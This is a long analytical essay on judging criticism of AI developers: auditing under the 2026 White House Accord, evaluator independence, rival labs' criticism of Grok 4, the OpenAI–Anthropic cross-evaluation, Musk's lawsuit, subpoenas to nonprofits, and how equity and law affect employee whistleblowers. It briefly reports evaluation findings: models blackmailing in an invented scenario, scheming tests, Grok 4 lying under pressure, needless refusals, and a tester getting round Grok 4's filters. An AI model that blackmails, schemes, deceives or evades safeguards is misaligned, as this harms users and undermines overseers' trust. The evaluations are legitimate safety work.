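On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, appoint an internal team to check the monitoring and have a board committee oversee both. Each also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The auditor assesses whether the company's controls work as intended, and the board committee receives the report. The Accord does not require the company to publish the report.

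National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the Accord carries no penalties, names no auditors and gives no agency the job of checking compliance. Kumari's *US AI accord* observes that it also sets no common testing method. Each company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor and agree with it on the questions. OpenAI says its November agreements fulfil the Accord. They plausibly do, because the Accord asks for much less than Altman had promised two weeks before it.

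Financial auditing had a similar problem. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there, and it approved accounts that hid enormous debts. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit and by creating a body to inspect auditors, but the Accord includes neither measure.

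Commercial auditors want checks on their own industry. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes the absence of such checks as a giant loophole, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. Both pieces come from people in the business, and Desai's discloses that her firm sells these services. Accreditation would help established firms keep newcomers out, but it would also help the public if it tested whether auditors understood AI, since experience in checking ordinary software security doesn't guarantee that they do.

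The government has not yet filled these gaps. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027. The Accord says its steps might one day become law.

### Expertise and independence

A law could exclude anyone who had recently worked for a developer, owned its shares or accepted computing power from it. It would have kept Christiano out of the government's institute and METR out of most of its work. The people left would include capable academics and auditors, but few of them have trained a frontier model or watched one try to deceive its testers.

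Excluding insiders is worth it only if their ties silence them often enough. Suppose an evaluator with ties notices 80 per cent of serious faults but keeps quiet about a quarter of those, so she reports 60 per cent. An outsider who notices 40 per cent and reports them all would be the better choice only if the insider kept quiet about more than half of what she noticed. If both examine the model and their chances of reporting a fault are independent, at least one of them will report it 76 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that adding an evaluator without ties is usually better than replacing one who has them.

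Evaluation also still needs experienced people because the science is immature. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes researchers who doubt that test results reveal much about a model's behaviour in other settings. When there is no standard procedure, an evaluation depends more on the evaluator's judgement, so her experience and her conflicts of interest both matter more.

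Regulators could reduce the conflict of interest and keep the expertise by changing who appoints and pays evaluators. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, who answer to a public authority. Developers could pay into a common fund, which an outside body would use to hire evaluators, assign them to companies and rotate them every few years. METR's six people could still work in Anthropic's offices under this system, but Anthropic would have no say in whether they returned.

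## Criticism of a developer by its rivals

Researchers at competing developers understand frontier models as well as most evaluators do, and they can criticise a company in public without first signing a contract with it. But their employers may gain customers and recruits when a competitor looks careless.

Suppose half of all new models have a serious safety fault. A competitor's researchers complain about 80 per cent of the faulty models and, because complaining suits them, about 40 per cent of the sound ones too. Someone who hears a complaint and knows nothing else should be 67 per cent sure that the model is faulty. If the complaint came from a disinterested expert who also criticised 80 per cent of faulty models but only 10 per cent of sound ones, they should be 89 per cent sure. The competitor's interest is a reason to check the complaint, but it does not refute it. Even if the competitor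 complained equally often about sound and faulty models, the chance of a fault would still be 50 per cent.

### Grok 4 and the missing system card

xAI released its model Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. That same week an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, wrote on X that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked at a competitor, but that "it's not about competition". In *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*, Al-Sibai quotes his complaints that xAI had published nothing about tests for dangerous capabilities, that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, and that its "companion mode" seemed designed to make users emotionally dependent. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic,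 called the lack of documentation "reckless". He conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems too, but said they at least tested their models before release and wrote down what they found.

Barak also named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek as developers that publish such documents. He would have had no reason to praise four of OpenAI's other competitors if he had only wanted to win customers for OpenAI.

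Readers could check the main point without trusting either man, because anyone could look for a system card and find none. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, xAI had also promised to be open about its models' capabilities and risk assessments. The company did not reply when Nolan asked whether a card existed (*Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025).

Marks said that xAI did nothing to assess safety, which he could not have known. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's adviser, denied it but gave no results. Marks had better grounds for asking which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards.

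An anonymous LessWrong user tested Grok 4 on 10 and 11 July and published the results as *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025). By 15 July xAI had added simple filters for questions about chemical weapons, biological weapons and self-harm, but the user's methods still got round them. According to its sales page, *Grok 4* (2025), Microsoft also tested the model and found it "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated and offered. Microsoft had a reason to be harsh because it was OpenAI's largest investor, but it was also selling Grok 4, so it had little reason to warn customers about the model without cause.

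xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1 per cent of a large set of harmful requests, even when users tried to trick it. It was less reassuring on honesty, since the model lied in 43 per cent of cases in a test that put it under pressure to do so. On questions about problems in virology experiments, Grok 4 scored between 60 and 71 per cent, against 22 per cent for human experts.

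The card covers the versions on sale in August and doesn't give the dates of the tests, so the low rate of harmful answers may be due to safeguards that xAI added after the complaints. The card therefore doesn't show whether Marks or Hendrycks was right about July. But the virology scores largely settle Marks's last question. xAI itself thought that a model with this knowledge needed filters against biological weapons, and according to the anonymous tester, it sold the model without them for at least two days.

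xAI has since published more promptly. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, the company said it had tested that model before release. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August 2026, the day the model came out, although five days later the company corrected several results, including those on self-harm and honesty. The critics may have helped to bring this about, but new laws in Europe and California are at least as good an explanation.

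xAI also did not follow a document it had published. In August 2025 it issued a risk framework promising to keep its models' rate of dishonesty below 50 per cent on the test Grok 4 had taken. About a week later it released a coding model with a rate of 71.9 per cent, as a critic outside the companies noted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI argued that the result didn't matter much for a model that people would use mainly for programming. A former employee later told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever" at the company, The Decoder reported. The published tests show that this was an exaggeration, though the former employee had seen the company from inside.

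### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) describes OpenAI's.

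Anthropic mainly had one Claude model invent difficult situations and hold long conversations in them with the model under test. Another Claude model then scored the transcripts. OpenAI mostly used fixed sets of questions and simulated tasks.

| What the test measured | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes and attacks | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help; o3 and Sonnet 4 were much more cautious |
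| Needless refusals in extreme situations | Anthropic | o3 about 4%; Sonnet 4 under 1% |
| Blackmail in an invented scenario | Anthropic | o3 9%; o4-mini 1% |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 100% |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models declined up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
| Scheming in 13 scenarios, 100 runs each | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; almost no difference between the companies |

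Both companies took steps to be fair. They relaxed some of the outside filters on their models and exchanged results before publication to catch misunderstandings. Anthropic withheld the name of each model from the model that scored it, although a tested model could still give its own name. Anthropic also disclosed that it had built its set-up for Claude, and this design probably explains why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with their tools in about 6 per cent of transcripts. In a test of resistance to users' tricks, the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read many of the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from an automatic grader that had marked careful refusals as failures.

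Each company also chose its own tests, and a Claude model may score answers in Claude's style too highly. OpenAI had designed many of its scenarios to find faults in its own models, which could have made Claude look better. Both companies warned readers against using the results to rank the models precisely.

The most credible findings are those that favoured the competitor, because neither company gained anything by reporting them. Bowman and colleagues judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models. OpenAI reported that the Claude models did best when a user tried to talk them out of their original instructions. Anthropic's criticism of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 served its own interests, but OpenAI broadly accepted it and replied that GPT-5, which it had released that month, was better.

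That reply also shows that the companies had little to lose from the exercise. By August OpenAI had newer models to sell and Anthropic had updated Opus 4, so each could present the faults the other published as partly fixed. Each also knew that the other would soon publish a report on its models, which gave both a reason to be polite. A company with no interest in safety might well have taken part for the publicity, although letting a competitor look for faults with the filters relaxed would have carried some risk.

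Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, called for more such testing, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. But Bowman and colleagues expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because these take so much organising. They thought publishing tests that anyone could run was more practical. Relations between the companies were poor, and SQ Magazine reports that Anthropic had recently restricted OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service.

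The two companies do not appear to have announced a second round. Researchers in a programme run by Anthropic later tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 scenarios, without a matching exercise in return. A developer can test a competitor's models without its consent, but the competitor then has no reason to lift its filters or correct mistakes before publication.

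### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Elon Musk had far more at stake than Barak or Marks when he sued OpenAI in 2024, because he had founded xAI the year before. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman had broken a promise to run OpenAI as a charity and had enriched themselves. He wanted the court to award damages to the charity, remove Altman, and undo OpenAI's for-profit structure.

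OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a non-profit forever. It said Musk knew this and had sued because he could not control the company, Scripps News reported. In a countersuit in April 2025, it accused him of trying to slow OpenAI down for his own benefit. Two months earlier, a group led by Musk that included xAI had offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets, an offer OpenAI called a sham.

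There is some support for OpenAI's suspicion. Musk did not sue until he had a competing company, although OpenAI had taken investors' money since 2019. According to press reports, xAI dropped its status as a public benefit corporation in May 2024, a few months after he first sued. The remedy he wanted would also have disrupted OpenAI's plans to sell shares. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* notes that the remedy would have cast doubt on the safety conditions California had attached to OpenAI's conversion, which someone worried mainly about safety would have wanted to keep.

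Musk asked for the damages to go to the charity and not to himself, which is some evidence of good faith. But xAI would have benefited from a weakened OpenAI no matter who received the money, which makes that evidence weaker.

The trial did not settle the question, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors, whose verdict was advisory, reached it in less than two hours on 18 May 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and said she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The related claim against Microsoft also failed. Musk had testified that he waited because he believed Altman's reassurances, according to International Business Times UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours*.

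The jurors stopped at the first question on their form (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026), so they did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise or why Musk had sued. The verdict also left open whether donors to a charity like OpenAI can bring such a case. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and pledged to appeal (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

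Musk's interest in xAI doesn't show that his complaint about the charity was wrong. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had no competing company to protect, and they too thought OpenAI's conversion needed binding conditions. Musk's lawsuit also produced the sworn testimony and internal documents about Altman's dismissal in 2023. Few disinterested donors could have paid for such a lawsuit. Although a rich competitor is a poor judge of a developer's motives, he has the money and the incentive to get its documents into court.

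### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI used the same lawsuit to investigate whether Musk was behind its other critics. In 2025 it sent subpoenas, legally enforceable demands for documents, to at least seven non-profit groups. Six of them were not involved in the case, according to the news summary site Particle News.

One of the groups was Encode, which had criticised OpenAI's restructuring and supported SB 53, a California bill to make large AI developers more open about safety. *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas in August, one on Encode and one on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's at dinner time. Calvin says, in an account reprinted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, that OpenAI demanded all his private communications about the bill. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called The Midas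 Project, received similar demands. OpenAI asked him to identify every source of funding, not just Musk, with dates and amounts (The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, because it had sided with Musk early in the case. He added that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had only asked for it to match other standards. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the groups kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them", according to another report in The Decoder.

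Calvin replied that Musk had nothing to do with Encode, and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. OpenAI had also asked for documents about Meta, but Gizmodo reports that in Calvin's case no documents about Meta or Musk existed. Johnston also denied any contact with Musk, and said he would have told OpenAI so if it had asked. He pointed out that his group had called xAI much worse than OpenAI, which a group secretly working for xAI's owner would be unlikely to do. OpenAI does not appear to have published evidence that Musk funded either group.

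OpenAI had a fair reason to ask Encode about Musk, because Encode had filed a brief supporting him. Courts and readers benefit from knowing whether a party to a case has paid its supporters. But that does not justify asking for every donor to a group outside the case, or for private messages about a bill. OpenAI could have sent a letter asking only about money from Musk and his companies, then subpoenaed only the groups that refused to answer or gave reason for doubt.

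Proof of such funding would have been a reason to check these groups' claims, but it would not have refuted them. The subpoenas burdened sincere and insincere critics alike. Johnston said insurers had refused to cover his group because of news reports about its subpoena. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the subpoenas among the reasons leaders of other charities remain uneasy about the OpenAI Foundation.

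### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He also blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he thought would hurt start-ups. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 in September, and Governor Newsom had since signed it.

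Amodei replied that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main duties. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company would gain nothing by harming them. The exemption is the stronger point because anyone can check it in the law, and it largely answers the claim about start-ups. Sacks had interests of his own, as a venture capitalist and as an official in an administration that opposed state rules on AI. Neither his interests nor Anthropic's revenue proves that his charge or the company's warnings are false.

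Later statements by Anthropic's staff fit poorly with the suggestion that the company uses fear as a sales technique. In September 2026, after a colleague resigned with a public warning, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Marks also publicly supported parts of the colleague's warning, Fortune (2026) reported. A company that used fear only to attract business would hardly want senior researchers to say this two months before it sold shares. Their statements are good evidence that they believe the danger is real, but not that their estimates are right or that Anthropic's preferred laws would help.

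The charge of regulatory capture is more persuasive when it is about harm to Anthropic's large competitors than about harm to start-ups. SB 53 requires big developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models. Anthropic already published both, so the law required little new work from it and more from less open companies. xAI (2025) wrote a new framework that December and said in its opening paragraphs that it complied with the law. Anthropic therefore probably gained some advantage over xAI, but the public also gained a legal right to the kind of document that Barak and Marks had complained was missing. Whether SB 53 is a good law depends on how much companies disclose under it and whether California enforces it, and Anthropic's advantage doesn't settle either question.

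## Employees who leave and criticise

Rivals such as Barak and Marks can criticise what a developer publishes, but only people who have worked there know how it makes its decisions. Developers pay most of these people partly in shares, so an employee's savings may depend on the reputation of the company she wants to criticise. Her savings may sometimes also depend on a promise not to criticise it.

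### How shares pay for silence

A developer usually grants a new employee shares that vest, or become hers, gradually, often over four years. If she leaves, she loses the unvested shares. Many companies also make her wait before any shares vest. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI cut this wait from the usual 12 months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December. xAI made a cut similar to OpenAI's first one. A shorter wait means that a new employee loses less by resigning early.

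Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because the company decides when people may sell, how much, and whether those who have left can take part. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20 per cent of the holdings of people with at least two years' service, and no more than $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The offer included former employees. OpenAI set lower sale limits for former employees than for current ones until June 2024, when it promised to treat them alike. Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026) describes a former OpenAI researcher with about $700,000 of equity that he thought overvalued and could not sell.

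Suppose an employee leaves with $2 million of vested equity, and the company will cancel the equity unless she signs a promise never to criticise the company. Refusing to sign would cost her $2 million, so she will refuse only if the freedom to speak is worth more than that to her, whether for reasons of conscience or because she expects to gain from speaking.

Refusing may cost her less than the full value of the equity. If she thinks there is a one in four chance that the company would cancel it, the expected cost is $500,000. If she also doubts that she could sell the shares for more than half their official price, the expected cost falls to $250,000 or less, and her refusal is weaker evidence of what she believes.

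Such a contract also makes other people's silence hard to interpret. If 100 people leave a company in a year, 30 of them have serious worries about safety, and 29 of those 30 sign, the public hears one critic and may assume that the other 99 were content. Outsiders who know about the contract can avoid reading silence as contentment, but a company can also forbid people to mention the contract.

### OpenAI's exit terms

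Until May 2024, when the news site Vox revealed them, OpenAI used contracts that restricted criticism by former employees. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox's report that the terms banned criticism for life, and that even acknowledging the terms existed violated them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement when he left in April 2024. He had gradually lost confidence that the company's leaders would handle AGI responsibly. He estimated that the vested equity he was risking was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the NZ Herald. TIME puts it at about $2 million. The difference hardly matters, since nobody could know what the units would eventually sell for.

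Altman apologised the day after the first report. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published leaked documents which, according to Gizmodo, showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers putting former employees' equity at risk. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, but ignorance is a poor excuse because the clause concerned his employees' savings.

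On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements* adds that the company promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released most people who had already signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the exception was people with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Outsiders therefore still could not tell whether these people were silent because they had no criticisms.

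Kokotajlo kept his equity, but his refusal is no weaker as evidence, because he expected to lose the money when he refused. Likewise, OpenAI's statement that it had never enforced the clause is little comfort to the people who signed, because they couldn't have known that it never would.

He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined, so he could say that OpenAI was reckless but not necessarily describe the incidents that had convinced him. Soon after leaving, he wrote that he wasn't sure what he would want to say and that the prospect of media attention scared him a little. This hesitation suggests that he wasn't planning a profitable career as a critic.

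In July 2024, after LessWrong users discussed former employees' contracts, an Anthropic co-founder confirmed that some of the company's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses. Anthropic said that former employees who had signed them could disclose them, and that it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. Its terms were milder than OpenAI's, since there was no public sign that it had threatened anyone's vested equity, but like OpenAI it corrected them only when outsiders were asking about them.

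### The "right to warn" letter and the brief in Musk's lawsuit

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. They argued that developers have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that ordinary whistleblower laws are inadequate because they mostly protect reports of illegal acts, while much of what worried the signatories was legal.

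They asked developers to make four promises:

- They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
- They would let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would support open criticism, as long as it protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

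The fourth promise would be the riskiest for a developer, since an employee might publish a trade secret in the mistaken belief that it revealed a danger. Any company that expects little criticism risks little by making the first, and OpenAI had largely made it two weeks earlier.

Six of the signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Signing anonymously carries little risk unless the employer identifies the signatory, so it is weaker evidence of conviction than Kokotajlo's refusal. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the group had made few specific allegations, and considered whether their agreements with OpenAI explained this. Readers could not tell from the letter whether the signatories knew something alarming but could not disclose it, or had nothing alarming to disclose.

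Twelve former OpenAI employees, again including Kokotajlo, were more specific in April 2025, when they asked the court in Musk's lawsuit to consider a brief opposing OpenAI's restructuring. They said that the charity's control was essential to the mission, and that OpenAI had used this control to recruit people. They were good witnesses on recruitment because OpenAI had recruited them. Anyone in the group who still held OpenAI equity was also opposing a change meant to make the company more attractive to investors.

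One of the twelve, Todor Markov, had since joined Anthropic. He told the court that Altman was a person of low integrity who had used the company's charter as a smokescreen. Markov had first-hand experience of OpenAI, but his new employer stood to benefit if OpenAI had trouble raising money. His judgement of Altman's character therefore deserves more caution than the group's account of what OpenAI told recruits. A month later, OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control. OpenAI had also been negotiating with two attorneys general, so outsiders can't tell how much the brief contributed.

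### Leike and Coxon

Jan Leike criticised OpenAI three days after Sutskever's departure became public. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed to study how to control future AI. TIME reported that on 28 May 2024, 11 days after those posts, he announced that he had joined Anthropic.

It is not publicly known how much leaving cost him. He had worked at OpenAI for more than three years and must have had substantial vested equity. He posted his criticism six days before OpenAI released its former employees from their promises, so if he had refused to sign, he was risking that equity just as Kokotajlo was. But he may already have been discussing a job with Anthropic, which could offer him a salary, new shares and a team. A researcher of his standing did not need to criticise OpenAI to get such a job, but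 doing so can't have hurt his chances.

Leike's complaint about computing power is credible whatever his motives, because Kahn's six sources described the same shortage. Altman also acknowledged that OpenAI had more to do. Leike's move to Anthropic is much weaker evidence about Anthropic. It suggests that he thought the company a better place to do safety research, but he lacked the inside knowledge of it that he had of OpenAI. Since joining, he has had the same financial reason to favour Anthropic as any other employee with shares.

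Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, aged 27, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* quotes his complaint that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were gambling with people's lives. He wanted developers to coordinate, and thought that even a temporary halt to improving models might be necessary.

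One employee left Anthropic after four months, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Employees had to stay for six months before any shares vested. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". If he had stayed, his first shares would have vested in early November, shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing.

Neither Coxon nor Anthropic has said how large his grant was. If it was worth $4 million over four years, the first instalment, for six months' work, would have been $500,000, and he had already worked two thirds of that time. He also gave up the later shares, but he would have had to work for those, and he could earn money elsewhere instead. A rough estimate of his sacrifice is therefore the first instalment plus whatever the rest of the job would have paid above his next-best option.

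Coxon could have waited two months, collected his shares and then published the same posts. Giving them up shows that he either thought the matter urgent or wanted readers to believe him, and someone who only wanted to damage Anthropic would have had little reason to forfeit so much. His post received more than 125 million views, and a person who wanted fame might give up half a million dollars for an audience of that size.

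Two details make opportunism a less likely explanation. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors and that he was worried about what pressure would make it do later, which made his story less dramatic. He also still held OpenAI equity, so an opportunist in his position would have attacked Anthropic and spared OpenAI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he is sincere, and Hubinger's reply is some evidence that Coxon's fears are not unusual inside the company.

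His admission also limits what the resignation shows about Anthropic's conduct. He did not report a skipped test or a false statement. Outsiders learned that a researcher who had seen the work at two developers was frightened by where it was heading, but this is not testimony that Anthropic had broken its own rules.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn, did not choose to give up their salaries. A loss that someone else imposes does not show whether the person who bears it is sincere, and it also gives that person a grievance.

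Two of the three fired employees had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI implied in his exit call that he had leaked its intellectual property to outside safety organisations. He denied doing so. The three published a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. They warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

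OpenAI said that it agreed with their recommendations and had not dismissed anyone for raising concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes the company's claim that an investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". Outsiders can't assess that claim without seeing the findings. OpenAI could show them to someone both sides accept, such as a retired judge, who could decide whether the dismissals were justified without revealing the company's secrets.

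OpenAI's reversal in 2024 probably made it easier for the three to speak. They could publish their letter within days without risking their vested equity. Kokotajlo had no such assurance when he left. The letter is therefore weaker evidence of conviction, but it let the public hear their side, which is worth more than a stronger signal from the occasional person willing to give up their equity.

Former employees of AI developers also testified to New York's City Council that month. Council members can ask witnesses whether they still own shares or work for a competitor, which readers of a post on X usually can't do. But testifying does not by itself release witnesses from confidentiality agreements, so they may have to withhold the most useful details.

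### What Anthropic's listing changes

Since 19 November 2026, anyone has been able to look up what an Anthropic employee's shares are worth. Before that, the price came from occasional funding rounds, and a critic could only guess how much money a warning might cost her. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at just over $97, against the offer price of $83.

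Employees still can't sell all their shares at once. A lock-up agreement stops existing shareholders from selling straight after the listing, and Anthropic releases their shares in stages. The figures below are the maximum numbers in the prospectus, as given in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. They predate Anthropic's decision to increase the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million. The calendar dates assume a prospectus dated 18 November.

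| When shares become available | Date | Maximum number |
|---|---|---|
| First trading day | 19 November 2026 | 316 million |
| 27th and 48th days after the prospectus | 15 December and 5 January | 299 million each |
| 62nd and 76th days after the prospectus | 19 January and 2 February | 349 million each |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | Not fixed | 1.7 billion |
| Five dates, 13 to 69 days after those results | Not fixed | 474 million each |
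| Second full trading day after first-quarter 2027 results, or the 180th day after the prospectus | 17 May 2027 at the latest | 3 billion |
| Four dates, 34 to 76 days after the first-quarter results | Not fixed | 449 million each |
| Second full trading day after second-quarter 2027 results | Not fixed | 562 million |

Further releases follow. The stages in the first 76 days cover current and former employees, consultants, directors and officers other than the founders, and some other shareholders. Investors and founders have their own timetables.

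Anthropic also restricts when employees can sell their shares. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that they could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results. After that, most must use a trading plan that fixes the number, price and date of each sale in advance. The law requires at least 30 days between making the plan and selling, and Anthropic is extending this to 60 days for many employees.

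An employee with $2 million of vested shares at the offer price would lose $100,000 if she warned the public about Anthropic and the price fell by 5 per cent. If she had already sold 10 per cent and then another 35 per cent of her original holding, she would have $1.1 million left at that price, and the same fall would cost her $55,000. Under OpenAI's old terms, refusing to sign would have put the whole $2 million at risk. The first day's rise added about $340,000 to her shares, so she might not notice the effect of her own warning.

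The listing therefore lowers the financial risk of criticism for people whose shares have vested, and many of them can now afford to resign. Unvested shares still discourage both. An employee due to receive another $2 million in shares over the next year loses that money if she leaves, and may lose it if she annoys her managers.

The trading rules bar an employee from setting up a plan to sell shares while she has information that investors lack and would consider important, such as knowledge of a serious hidden fault. If she keeps quiet about the fault, she has to hold shares that she believes are overpriced. If she reveals it, the price may fall before she can sell, and the more serious the fault, the more she stands to lose.

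A stock market listing can also create a new conflict of interest, because a critic can bet that the share price will fall and then publish her warning. Companies usually forbid employees to make such bets, and insider trading law applies to former employees. But readers of a resignation letter should now want to know whether the writer owns shares in the company and whether she, or anyone paying her, has bet against it.

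### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of AI developers who make certain disclosures. Developers may not punish these employees for the disclosures or use a contract to prevent them. The law applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, which includes the leading developers.

Covered employees are narrowly defined as those whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping with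 a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

The employee can take her concern to California's attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it. If she sues over retaliation and shows that her disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

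SB 53 meets part of the demand in the 2024 letter, because a covered employee can report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. But it would have done little in the best-known cases. Coxon trained models, so he may not have counted as a covered employee, and he addressed the public, which is not among the law's permitted recipients. Nor are outside evaluators. If OpenAI dismissed Balesni for talking to them, as he believes, SB 53 would not obviously protect him, although he had worked on safety. Contractors and advisers don't count as covered employees either. The law also does not stop a company from paying a departing employee not to criticise it in public, as long as she can still report to the authorities.

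Older laws fill some of the gaps. California protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, whether to a government agency or to someone at work who can deal with it. Now that Anthropic is listed, federal law also protects its employees when they report suspected fraud against shareholders to their superiors, a federal agency or Congress. For instance, if Anthropic described its safeguards falsely in its prospectus, an employee could report that as suspected shareholder fraud even if she did not work on safety.

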